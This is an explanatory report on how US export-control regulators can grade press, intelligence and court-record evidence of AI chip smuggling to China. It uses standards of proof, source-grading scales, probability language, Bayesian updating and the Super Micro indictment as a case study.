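# Evidence of AI chip smuggling: how regulators can weigh press, intelligence and research sources

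## What regulators must decide about AI chip smuggling, and how much proof each decision needs

AI chip smuggling is the physical movement of advanced AI chips into China in breach of United States export controls. An AI chip here is a processor for training or running AI models that is powerful enough to fall under those controls, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. BIS first restricted the chips in October 2022. It restated its reasons in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025): China uses such chips for military planning and logistics, for autonomous military systems and for designing weapons, including nuclear ones.

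The controls require a licence rather than ban exports outright. Anyone who wants to send such a chip to China needs permission from BIS, including a foreign company that bought the chip lawfully and wants to send it on. Since 17 November 2023 the requirement has also covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they are located, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences for certain chips, but in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. A photograph of an advanced Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre therefore doesn't prove a breach unless regulators also know which model it is, when it arrived and whether a licence covered it.

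### How the chips travel, and where they leave the lawful chain

Many of the people who end up using Nvidia's chips never deal with Nvidia. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels. Some customers buy from Nvidia directly, some buy from companies that build the chips into servers, such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others buy through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They usually work with resellers, which are small, numerous and spread all over the world. The chips end up in a data centre, whose owner may use the computing power or rent it out.

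Diversion means sending chips to a place or user other than the one declared or authorised, and it can happen at nearly every handover. The buyer may not exist. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024) mentions press reports of a fake company with its own website and email domain, and of shipments labelled as tea or toys. A real reseller may sell to a customer it never named, or servers may reach the declared data centre and be moved later. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already gone. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

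A different company, often in a different country, holds the paperwork for each handover, so probably no one has the complete record. Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to track chips once a foreign company owns them, unless the company's government has agreed to cooperate.

### Smuggling and renting

A Chinese company can get computing power without importing chips by renting time on chips in another country, such as Malaysia. This is not smuggling, though outsiders can easily confuse the two. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, partly because data centres there were serving Chinese customers and probably also because some chips went on to China. A jump in Malaysian imports is therefore consistent with either renting or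 smuggling.

BIS had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers and data centres anywhere in the world to have a licence if they know that the chips will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. That limit is roughly the power of 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

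What the law said before that date is in dispute. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered such renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill in Congress on the apparent premise that it lacked the power to regulate remote access. That premise seems to conflict with BIS's current position. People may therefore agree on the facts of a rental deal from 2024 or 2025 and still disagree about whether it was a violation.

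### Who decides

BIS handles licences, inspections and civil penalties, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. This split matters most for resellers abroad, because BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, while the Justice Department has to indict someone and then get another country to hand that person over.

Singapore and Malaysia, both transit countries, do not enforce US export controls, but they do police false declarations under their own laws. A prosecutor there must establish whether someone lied about where the servers were going, and could in principle prove the lie without showing that any chips reached China. Both governments also control records that the US government lacks. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. BIS now requires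 licences for most shipments of advanced chips to both countries and three others.

### The ladder of decisions

Between a first rumour and a prison sentence lie at least seven decisions, and they do not all need the same proof:

| Decision | Who takes it | What the evidence must support |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | BIS | A possible violation |
| End-use check | BIS, usually with the host government's help | No set threshold |
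| Notice that a licence is required | BIS | An "unacceptable risk", or reasonable cause to believe |
| Refusal of a licence | BIS | A judgement about risk and policy |
| Entity List addition | A committee of US departments | Reasonable cause to believe, on specific facts |
| Civil penalty | BIS, after the chance of a hearing | A violation is more probable than not |
| Criminal conviction | A federal court | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including wilfulness |

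The first two steps, opening an investigation and requesting an end-use check, need very little proof. The statute behind the controls, in U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* and the section that follows it, lets the Commerce Department demand records, subpoena witnesses and inspect goods abroad, and it sets no level of proof for any investigation or check. Under BIS's *Part 766*, the rulebook for enforcement cases, agents investigate "apparent" violations, which include merely possible ones, so an anonymous tip is enough. In an end-use check, officials visit to confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, they should be. A check made after delivery is called a post-shipment verification. In practice, staffing and access limit these checks. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but so costly that they suit only high-risk exports, and a foreign government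 can fail to schedule one.

BIS can send an exporter a notice that shipments to a particular customer now need a licence. Under the December 2024 text of BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, an unacceptable risk is enough to justify a notice if BIS suspects that the customer is a front for a company already on the Entity List. If no listed company is behind the customer, BIS needs the same grounds as for a new listing. The November 2026 rule also lets BIS send a notice when there is an unacceptable risk that chips will end up in the kind of data centre the rule restricts.

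BIS can refuse a licence without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so a standard of proof hardly applies. For countries newly under a licence requirement, National Law Review (2026) lists the criteria BIS will consider as the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well that country works with BIS. BIS could turn down an applicant with a spotless record on those criteria. Evidence of past diversion would surely count against an applicant, but outsiders can infer very little from a refusal about whether such evidence exists.

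The Entity List names foreign companies and people that can receive controlled goods only under a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide on additions. They need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A hunch is not enough, because someone has to be able to write down what the company did. The regulation sets no probability for "reasonable cause".

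A listing is not a finding of guilt, though people often read it as one. BIS's 2025 guidance says it may list a foreign company "even where no violation of the EAR occurs" (the EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the controls). BIS can list a company just for stalling an inspection or giving inspectors false information. It can also consider a company a significant risk for reasons outside the company's control, such as its government repeatedly blocking checks. If BIS listed Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that US officials have reportedly wanted to list, the entry alone would not establish that the company smuggled chips.

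BIS can act faster by issuing a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from US exports for up to 180 days. BIS can do this without hearing from the company first, but it must show that a violation is imminent. Under Part 766, "imminent" can mean either close in time or likely, and BIS does not need to know when the violation would happen.

Civil enforcement has its own standards of proof, which rise at each stage. BIS can send a warning letter when a violation "may have occurred". To open a formal case, it needs reason to believe that one did occur. To win before an administrative law judge, it must show that the violation more likely than not occurred. In a 2009 order, BIS recorded that a judge applied this test to a man charged with exporting a vessel to Cuba without a licence, found the charge proved and recommended an $8,000 penalty. Penalties in chip cases could be far larger,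 because the statute allows a fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A $50 million server sale could therefore bring a $100 million penalty.

These hearings also admit a wider range of evidence than a criminal trial. Under Part 766, the courtroom rules of evidence don't apply, so the judge admits whatever is relevant and decides how much weight to give it. A news article or an unclassified summary of an intelligence report could go into the record. In many cases, the company settles first, and no judge tests the evidence.

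A conviction requires far more proof. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the rules "willfully", and an individual faces up to 20 years in prison. The rules of evidence apply and the defence can cross-examine witnesses, so a case fails if its best source insists on staying anonymous.

### What "knowledge" means

Many of the rules apply only if a company had "knowledge" that its goods would be diverted. Nvidia and the server builders, for example, are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they knew that it meant to divert them. But the legal definition of knowledge is wide. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is the case or will happen, wording that has been in the regulations since 1996 and that BIS quoted in 2004. Officials can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it has or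 tries not to find out. The November 2026 rule on renting uses the same definition (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

A red flag is a feature of a transaction that obliges the exporter to ask further questions before shipping. BIS's 2025 guidance lists eleven for AI chips, including a customer with almost no online presence, a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run them. An exporter that ignores red flags, or deliberately avoids seeing them, risks being found to have known about the violation.

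The standards in the table set how sure the decision-maker must be of each thing to be proved, including the exporter's "knowledge". They are separate from "high probability", which is part of what knowledge means. In a civil case that depends on knowledge, BIS must show it is more likely than not that the exporter was aware of a high probability of diversion. A criminal case also requires wilfulness, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. One company's conduct can lead to both kinds of case. In July 2025 an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution over sales to China. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes both parts of it, a guilty plea with the Justice Department and a settlement with BIS that depended on what the company had reason to know.

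### Enough for one step, too weak for the next

Suppose a newspaper quotes two unnamed former employees of a Singapore reseller who say it sent forty servers to Shenzhen. That is more than enough to open an inquiry and a good reason for an end-use check. The article can also be a warning that the company that supplied the servers should not ignore, even if it is too weak to prove that the reseller diverts chips. If the supplier ships another forty without asking questions, BIS may later cite the article as evidence of knowledge.

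An Entity List decision depends a good deal on how detailed the article is. Dates, serial numbers and the name of the receiving company start to look like specific facts, while a quote like "everyone in the office knew" does not. For a civil penalty, BIS would want the invoices or sworn testimony from one of the employees. For a conviction, prosecutors would need to show what a particular person at the reseller intended, and the article may contain no evidence of that.

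It makes sense for the standard of proof to rise like this because mistakes in the later decisions do more harm. A pointless inspection wastes a few days of an official's time, but a mistaken listing can ruin a company, and a mistaken conviction sends an innocent person to prison. The early steps also produce evidence for the later ones, so a weak source can be worth acting on even when nobody would rely on it in court. If inspectors in Singapore find forty working servers with the right serial numbers, the newspaper's story becomes doubtful. If they find replicas, BIS has specific evidence of its own and no longer has to rely on the newspaper.

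## How to grade a source and a claim

When someone reports that a reseller has sent chips to China, officials have to judge the person and the story separately, because a careful customs officer can pass on a false rumour and a convicted smuggler can hand over a genuine invoice. British naval intelligence devised a scheme for grading both during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it, often called the Admiralty code. Each report gets a letter for how far officials can trust the source (source reliability) and a number for how likely the claim is to be true (information credibility).

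### Letters for sources, numbers for claims

Dragos has posted online the definitions from a NATO standard of January 2003. In shortened form they are:

| Letter | The source | Number | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: certainly has a different origin from what officials already know |
| B | Usually reliable: right in the past, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely, but may not be independent |
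| C | Fairly reliable: occasional past use, some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
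| F | Unknown: no past use | 6 | Unknown: nothing to compare it with |

Any letter can go with any number. F and 6 come last, but they are not the worst grades. F is for sources the regulator doesn't know, which probably include many of the people who tip it off about chips.

Suppose a clerk at a freight company tells officials that a Malaysian reseller sent twenty servers to Hong Kong in March. The clerk has given them good information several times, with one mistake, so they grade the source B. Nobody else has reported the shipment, but the reseller often ships goods to Hong Kong, so they grade the claim 3, making the full grade B3.

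The other report comes from a rival reseller that has often accused competitors of smuggling and has usually been wrong, so it gets a D as a source. This time the rival gives a flight number and a cargo weight, and both match an airline record that officials already hold. If officials are certain that the rival did not get these details from that record, the claim counts as confirmed and the report is a D1. If the rival could have bought the same record from a trade-data company, the highest grade they can give is D2. Either grade covers only the claim that cargo of that weight was on that flight. The airline record may not show what was in the crates, so the claim that they held H100s needs a separate grade.

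Grades 3 to 5 depend on how well a claim fits the target's known behaviour, which makes them less reliable for smuggling because smugglers work hard to look ordinary. The first true report that a respectable distributor is diverting chips will conflict with the information on file, so a grader who follows the definitions would mark it "doubtful".

### What graders do with the scale

In practice people tend to merge the two ratings. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. He gave them one half of a report's grade and asked how probable each possible value of the other half was. Ten captains treated the ratings as independent, so knowing that a source was a B didn't change their estimates for the number. The other 27 expected the two to match, with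 A going with 1, B with 2 and so on.

Samet also describes an earlier Army field exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had a matching pair, and 74% of them had the same grade, B2. When so many reports share a grade, the grades do little to help anyone choose which report to follow up first.

Graders also disagree, mostly about the number they give the claim. In another experiment that Samet describes, officers on an intelligence course gave a different letter from their instructors about 15% of the time and a different number about 49% of the time. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve the results. This is a problem because readers rely mainly on the number. When Samet's captains had to choose between a report with the better letter and one with the better number, they chose the better number about three times out of four.

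The captains largely agreed on how to rank the grades but disagreed widely about what each grade meant. Some thought a report from a "fairly reliable" source had a 40% chance of being true, and others thought 80%. For a "not usually reliable" source, their answers ranged from 15% to 70%. On average, they gave a B3 report a 67% chance of being true, a D1 report 81% and a D2 report 64%. By those averages, the unreliable rival's report is more likely to be true than the trusted clerk's if its information is independent, and slightly less likely if it might not be.

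The exact averages shouldn't carry much weight. They come from a small paper exercise fifty years ago about an imaginary attack on a camp, and Samet dropped twelve other officers because their answers were incoherent. He concluded that a single probability should replace the double grade. He thought it reasonable for the letter and number to go together, since a source's record is the best guide to a claim when nothing else is known, but he still saw a use for keeping each source's record on file. Regulators may hear from the freight clerk again, so they have the same reason to keep the letter.

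### Probability words and confidence

US intelligence agencies write their conclusions under Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It does not apply to purely law-enforcement information, so a BIS agent's case file need not follow it, but officials will meet its vocabulary whenever an intelligence agency sends them an assessment of a chip buyer. Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from a fixed list:

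| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and concerns the basis for the judgement, including how much source material the analyst has, how good it is and how well the analyst understands the subject. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. An assessment might therefore read: "The reseller has probably diverted servers. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one former employee."

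Suppose officials put the chance of diversion at 30% for each of two resellers. They have inspected the first three times and read its accounts, but their only evidence on the second is a newspaper article. Another inspection would probably barely change their estimate for the first, but one inspection of the second could change that estimate a lot. If BIS has one inspector to send, the second reseller is the better choice.

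Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence*, call this property responsiveness to new information. They distinguish it from two other meanings of confidence: the reliability of the available evidence, and the range of opinion that reasonable people could hold. Each can vary without the others and, in their view, affects decisions differently. An official who reads only "low confidence" can't tell which of the three the analyst means. Probability and confidence are also partly related. It is hard to make sense of an analyst who calls diversion "almost certain" but professes low confidence, because weak evidence can't support a probability above 95%.

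Graders have trouble agreeing on how well a report meets the directive's standards. In *Better Together*, fifteen trained raters scored the reasoning in 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual raters' scores were unreliable, but the reliability of combined scores was good to excellent. The paper recommends using at least three raters. A regulator could apply this with little effort by having three people grade an important tip before they discuss it.

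### How readers understand the words

A fixed list of words helps only if readers know what is on it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from real US intelligence reports, each with a probability word from the directive. They asked for the lowest, best and highest percentage the word was meant to convey, and measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. Readers who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%. A link to the official table raised it to only 39%, and fewer than half of the people given the link clicked it. Readers who saw the percentages in brackets beside the words had an average overlap of 66%.

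That scoring was harsh, because a reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% would lose marks for giving a narrower range than the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, scored the same data without this penalty and got 51% for words alone and 82% for words with numbers in brackets. The ranking of the formats hardly changed, so the advice to put the number in the sentence still holds.

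Experts also interpret probability words inconsistently, and seem to have particular trouble with rare events. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought avalanches were "likely" if they would occur on 8 slopes out of 100. Some forecasters may treat even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high. A smuggling investigator could easily do the same, and call diversion "likely" when they mean it's much more likely than usual.

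Official scales also differ. According to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% to NATO and 66–100% to the UN's climate panel. An allied government may therefore use "likely" for a different range than the US government does.

A confidence level is more useful when it comes with a reason, as in "low confidence, because nobody has seen the shipping papers". Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, gave people descriptions of overseas military operations and asked whether they would approve or delay them. Percentages helped the participants understand the probability words but not the confidence levels. In a further experiment with 510 people, explaining why the analyst was uncertain brought their decisions more into line with the stated confidence.

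### How far one report should move an estimate

After grading a report, an official still has to decide what to believe about the company. That depends partly on the base rate, the share of all companies of that kind that divert chips. Nobody knows this share for chip resellers, so take 5% as an example. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the company diverts chips than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, connects them:

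**odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio**

A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If the likelihood ratio is 3, the new odds are 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3 in 22, or about 14%.

Counting companies may make this easier to see. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 resellers divert chips, and that 30% of the diverters and 10% of the honest companies are the subject of a report like this one. That makes 15 correct accusations and 95 false ones, so 15 of the 110 accused companies, again 14%, are guilty. The figure is low because honest resellers far outnumber diverters. An official who starts from a 5% probability of diversion would need a likelihood ratio above 19 to think diversion more likely than not.

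The ratio depends as much on how common a sign is among honest companies as on how common it is among diverters. If 60% of diverters and 40% of honest small resellers have no website, the ratio is only 1.5, so a missing website is only slight grounds for suspicion. Even a claim that is certainly true can have a ratio near 1. If honest resellers often send servers to Hong Kong under licence, proof that a particular reseller did so is weak evidence of diversion.

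The ratio of 3 is a guess, because nobody has counted how often newspapers accuse honest resellers. The base rate is a guess too, so the formula turns two guesses into a figure that looks measured. Wintle and colleagues describe a similar worry in a Canadian intelligence unit where Barnes ran a trial from 2004 to 2011. When Barnes encouraged staff to put figures such as 1/10 beside their probability words, they feared that readers would think the figures came from scientific calculation. The staff grew used to the numbers, and Barnes reported that people paid more attention to the judgements, though that doesn't show that the judgements were right.

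An official who reads an article and opens an inquiry has already guessed how strong the article is as evidence. Writing the guess down lets a colleague dispute it, and lets both of them see whether it affects the decision. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the starting probability of 5% to 7%, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 34%. Any probability in that range is high enough to make an inquiry reasonable but too low to justify a civil penalty.

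This reply is weaker when the right decision changes within the range, as it could for an Entity List addition. Officials should then report the whole range and look for better evidence. They should also vary the base rate. A ratio of 3 gives about a 3% probability of diversion if one reseller in a hundred diverts chips, and 43% if one in five does. Over time, an agency can also check its calibration, meaning whether the events it called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. It can check this only for companies where it eventually learned the truth, and those may not be typical.

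### Access and motive

ODNI lists many factors that affect a source's quality, including its expertise, the age of its information and the possibility of deception. Access and motive are worth asking about for every source, whether an anonymous caller or a government minister.

Access means how the source could know what they claim. A warehouse worker in Singapore can see crates leave and read the labels, but can't see where they end up. A former salesman may know only what the customer told him. Someone with no access might tell the same story whether or not the company diverted anything, in which case the likelihood ratio is about 1, however sincere the person is. Officials should also ask when the source last had access, because servers can leave a data centre the week after someone saw them there.

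A source's motive depends on what it gains if people believe the story and what it loses if the story proves false. A rival may win customers, and a dismissed employee may want revenge. A broker in Shenzhen who boasts of a steady supply of B200s is looking for buyers. The accused company has the best access to the facts but also the strongest reason to deny the story.

Sources with a motive to accuse are more likely to make false reports about honest companies, so their accusations are weaker evidence. The claim may still be true, and a source with a grudge may also have kept the invoices. A claim that damages the person making it usually deserves more weight, as when a sales manager admits forging a delivery address.

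### Many articles, one origin

Circular reporting occurs when several reports appear to confirm one another but all come from the same source. In a hypothetical case, a trade website quotes an unnamed broker who says that a reseller moved 300 servers to China. A newspaper repeats the figure and credits "industry reports". A think tank cites the newspaper, and a member of Congress cites the think tank in a letter to BIS. The trade website then runs a new article saying that Washington shares its concerns. An official now has five documents that all depend on one broker's claim.

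Official action can add to the confusion. If BIS opens an inquiry because of the newspaper article, and another paper reports that the company is "under investigation", the second story is true but adds no evidence of diversion.

The NATO definitions guard against this by reserving a 1 for claims that certainly have a different origin. Independent corroboration means exactly that: support from a second source that did not get its information from the first, or from the same place as the first. To find out whether they have it, officials can work backwards:

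1. Write the claim as one sentence, with the company, the goods, the quantity, the date and the destination.
2. In each document, find the passage that makes the claim and note whom it credits. Words like "reportedly" usually mean that the writer relied on someone else.
3. Follow each credit back until it reaches a person who saw the event or a record made at the time, or until the trail stops.
4. Put the documents in order of date and compare their details. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelled company name, suggests a shared origin.
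5. Where sources are anonymous, ask the reporters whether they relied on the same person. They may refuse to answer, and then independence remains unproven.
6. Count the origins instead of the documents, and grade each origin for access and motive.

When a second newspaper interviews the same broker, it checks whether the first quoted him correctly, but not whether his claims are true.

The five documents in the invented case count as one source because they all repeat the broker's claim. If that claim has a likelihood ratio of 3, it raises a 5% estimate to 14%. An official who treated the documents as five independent reports of the same strength would multiply the odds by 3 five times and arrive at 93%.

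## Court records: what charges, guilty pleas and verdicts establish

Chip smugglers leave behind purchase orders, bank transfers and messages, and prosecutors can force banks and suppliers to hand these over. Court files are therefore some of the most detailed public evidence of smuggling. They vary a lot in strength, because a file may hold anything from one agent's sworn statement to the verdict of a jury that has heard both sides.

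### Who has tested each document

| Document | Who writes it | Who has tested it | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A federal agent, under oath | A magistrate judge, for probable cause | The defence's account, and evidence the agent didn't need for an arrest |
| Indictment | Prosecutors | A grand jury, for probable cause | The defence's account, and the names of companies not charged |
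| Plea agreement | Prosecutors and the defendant's lawyers | A judge, who checks that some facts support the plea | Conduct that the two sides agreed to drop |
| Verdict | A jury | The same jury, beyond reasonable doubt | The jury's reasons, and any fact the charge didn't require |
| Forfeiture filing | Prosecutors | A judge, usually on whether the claim is more likely true than not | Often, who committed the crime |

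Probable cause means a fair probability that the person committed the crime, which can be lower than 50%. A complaint is the quickest way to reach that standard. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas smuggling case, the U.S. Department of Justice filed a sealed complaint against a man named Yuan on 28 November 2025, supported by an agent's affidavit. Four days later, another agent swore by telephone to the complaint against a man named Gong.

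Prosecutors obtain an indictment by presenting their evidence to a grand jury in secret, with no judge or defence lawyer in the room, so nobody has cross-examined the witnesses. Officials should still give an indictment more weight than an ordinary accusation, because prosecutors know they may have to prove the charges at trial and seldom bring a case they expect to lose. In Bayesian terms, an indictment should have a much higher likelihood ratio than a newspaper story with two anonymous sources.

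A guilty plea or verdict is stronger evidence for the charges than for the other statements in the court document. If the charge is conspiracy, prosecutors must prove that the defendants agreed to break the law. They don't have to prove the total value of the servers, so the court may never test a figure given in the background section.

A guilty plea is normally good evidence because the admission harms the person making it. But the prosecution and defence negotiate the statement of facts. A defendant wants to admit as little as possible, and prosecutors may leave out matters they are still investigating, so the admitted conduct is often only part of what happened. A defendant's claims about other people deserve more suspicion, because a defendant who helps prosecutors can hope for a shorter sentence.

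Forfeiture is the legal process by which the government takes ownership of goods or money connected with a crime. A civil forfeiture case is against the property itself, so it can go ahead when the suspects are abroad. If nobody claims a crate of servers, the government can win without anyone disputing its account of them.

Reporters often confuse criminal complaints with indictments. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* covers charges from March 2026 that the U.S. Department of Justice attributes to criminal complaints. Anyone who relied on the headline would think a grand jury had already approved the charges.

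### The Super Micro indictment

A grand jury in New York indicted three men linked to Super Micro on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed the indictment two days later. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. All three initially faced charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

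The alleged route began with a company in Southeast Asia that the indictment calls only "Company-1". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang told executives there to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, from which they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence for this.

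Prosecutors say the defendants used encrypted messages to discuss quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to hide the scheme. If the messages are genuine, they are better evidence than any trade record, because they show where the servers were going and what the men intended. Prosecutors also say security cameras filmed Sun preparing replica servers before an inspection.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) also summarises the indictment's account of how the orders got past Super Micro's own checks. As Company-1 bought more, the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all its servers. Under BIS's red flags,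 exporters should ask about such space, but a supplier that did so could still have received false documents.

Concealment, such as forging a lease, matters most for the criminal charge, which requires wilfulness, because someone who misunderstood the export rules would have little reason to do it.

The public version does not name Company-1, the brokers or, most importantly for a regulator, the buyers in China. Prosecutors generally avoid naming people and companies they have not charged. BIS may know the names from its part in the investigation, but a Malaysian or Singaporean official reading the public file would not learn which company to look at.

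### $2.5 billion bought, $510 million diverted

The indictment alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Many reports have merged the two sums. The $510 million, about a fifth of the total, is the only amount the published allegations give for servers reaching China.

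The true total could well be higher than $510 million, because that sum covers only a few weeks and prosecutors say "massive quantities" went to China over the whole scheme. If they are right, the amount that reached China is between $510 million and $2.5 billion. The Justice Department's announcements give no figure for shipments to China outside those weeks.

Some early press reports treated the full value of the purchases as the value of the diverted goods. In March 2026, Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the three men were accused of "helping smuggle at least $2.5 billion" of technology to China. Scannell's CNN report, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, also gave the full sum as the amount diverted. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* distinguished purchases from diversions,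 which shows that a reporter on deadline could avoid the error using the same material.

The New York prosecutors' press release is easy to misread. Its subtitle says the men "Conspired to Secretly Divert Billions of Dollars' Worth of Servers", without the word "allegedly". In a footnote much further down, the prosecutors tell readers to treat every fact as an allegation. The subtitle is defensible as a description of a plan, since people can conspire to divert more than they deliver, but a hurried reader will probably take it as the quantity delivered.

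Even the number of servers is unclear. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the national version of the announcement, quotes an FBI official referring to "hundreds of servers", while the New York version of his statement refers to "significant quantities". Both versions say that the defendants set out thousands of replicas. In another case, described below, 27 servers with H100s cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, and at $500,000 each it would still buy about 1,000. "Hundreds" is therefore probably too low, unless the servers were unusually expensive. Officials who need a quantity should take it from the indictment, not from the quotations in the press release.

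All these articles also go back to one document, so they count as a single source.

### Who has been convicted

The autumn 2026 conviction that some websites have reported in the Super Micro case came from a guilty plea, and no jury had heard the case by early December. Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He had pleaded not guilty in April, Tom's Hardware reported. He admitted the three counts listed in the March announcement and a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice.

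The plea was part of a deal, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), six months after Liaw's trial is due to start. Prosecutors often delay the sentencing of a defendant who has agreed to testify, so the date would fit a cooperation agreement, but neither report mentions one.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is free on a $5 million bond. The judge moved his trial from 2 November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer told the court in June that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang had not appeared in court as of October.

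Sun's guilty plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed. A conspiracy needs at least two people, so the plea also implies that somebody else took part. It doesn't prove that Liaw did, and a jury isn't allowed to treat one person's plea as proof of another's guilt. The plea also doesn't establish whether the servers that reached China were worth $510 million or several times as much.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). The subpoena means that prosecutors want the company's documents, and is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The company's own reviews are also weak evidence that it is innocent. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a board member's 2024 review of 11 export transactions found no evidence that anyone at the company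 knew of diversion. Prosecutors say the smuggling scheme was running when that review took place.

A separate case in Taiwan is easy to confuse with this one. In August 2026, prosecutors there charged nine people, including two former Super Micro employees and an Nvidia manager also surnamed Chang. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports the quantities in a much more useful form. Of 130 servers, 74 allegedly reached China (50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong) and 56 never left Taiwan. Officials can use this breakdown to count deliveries and attempts separately and to see which countries to ask for records.

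### Other cases, and what their figures count

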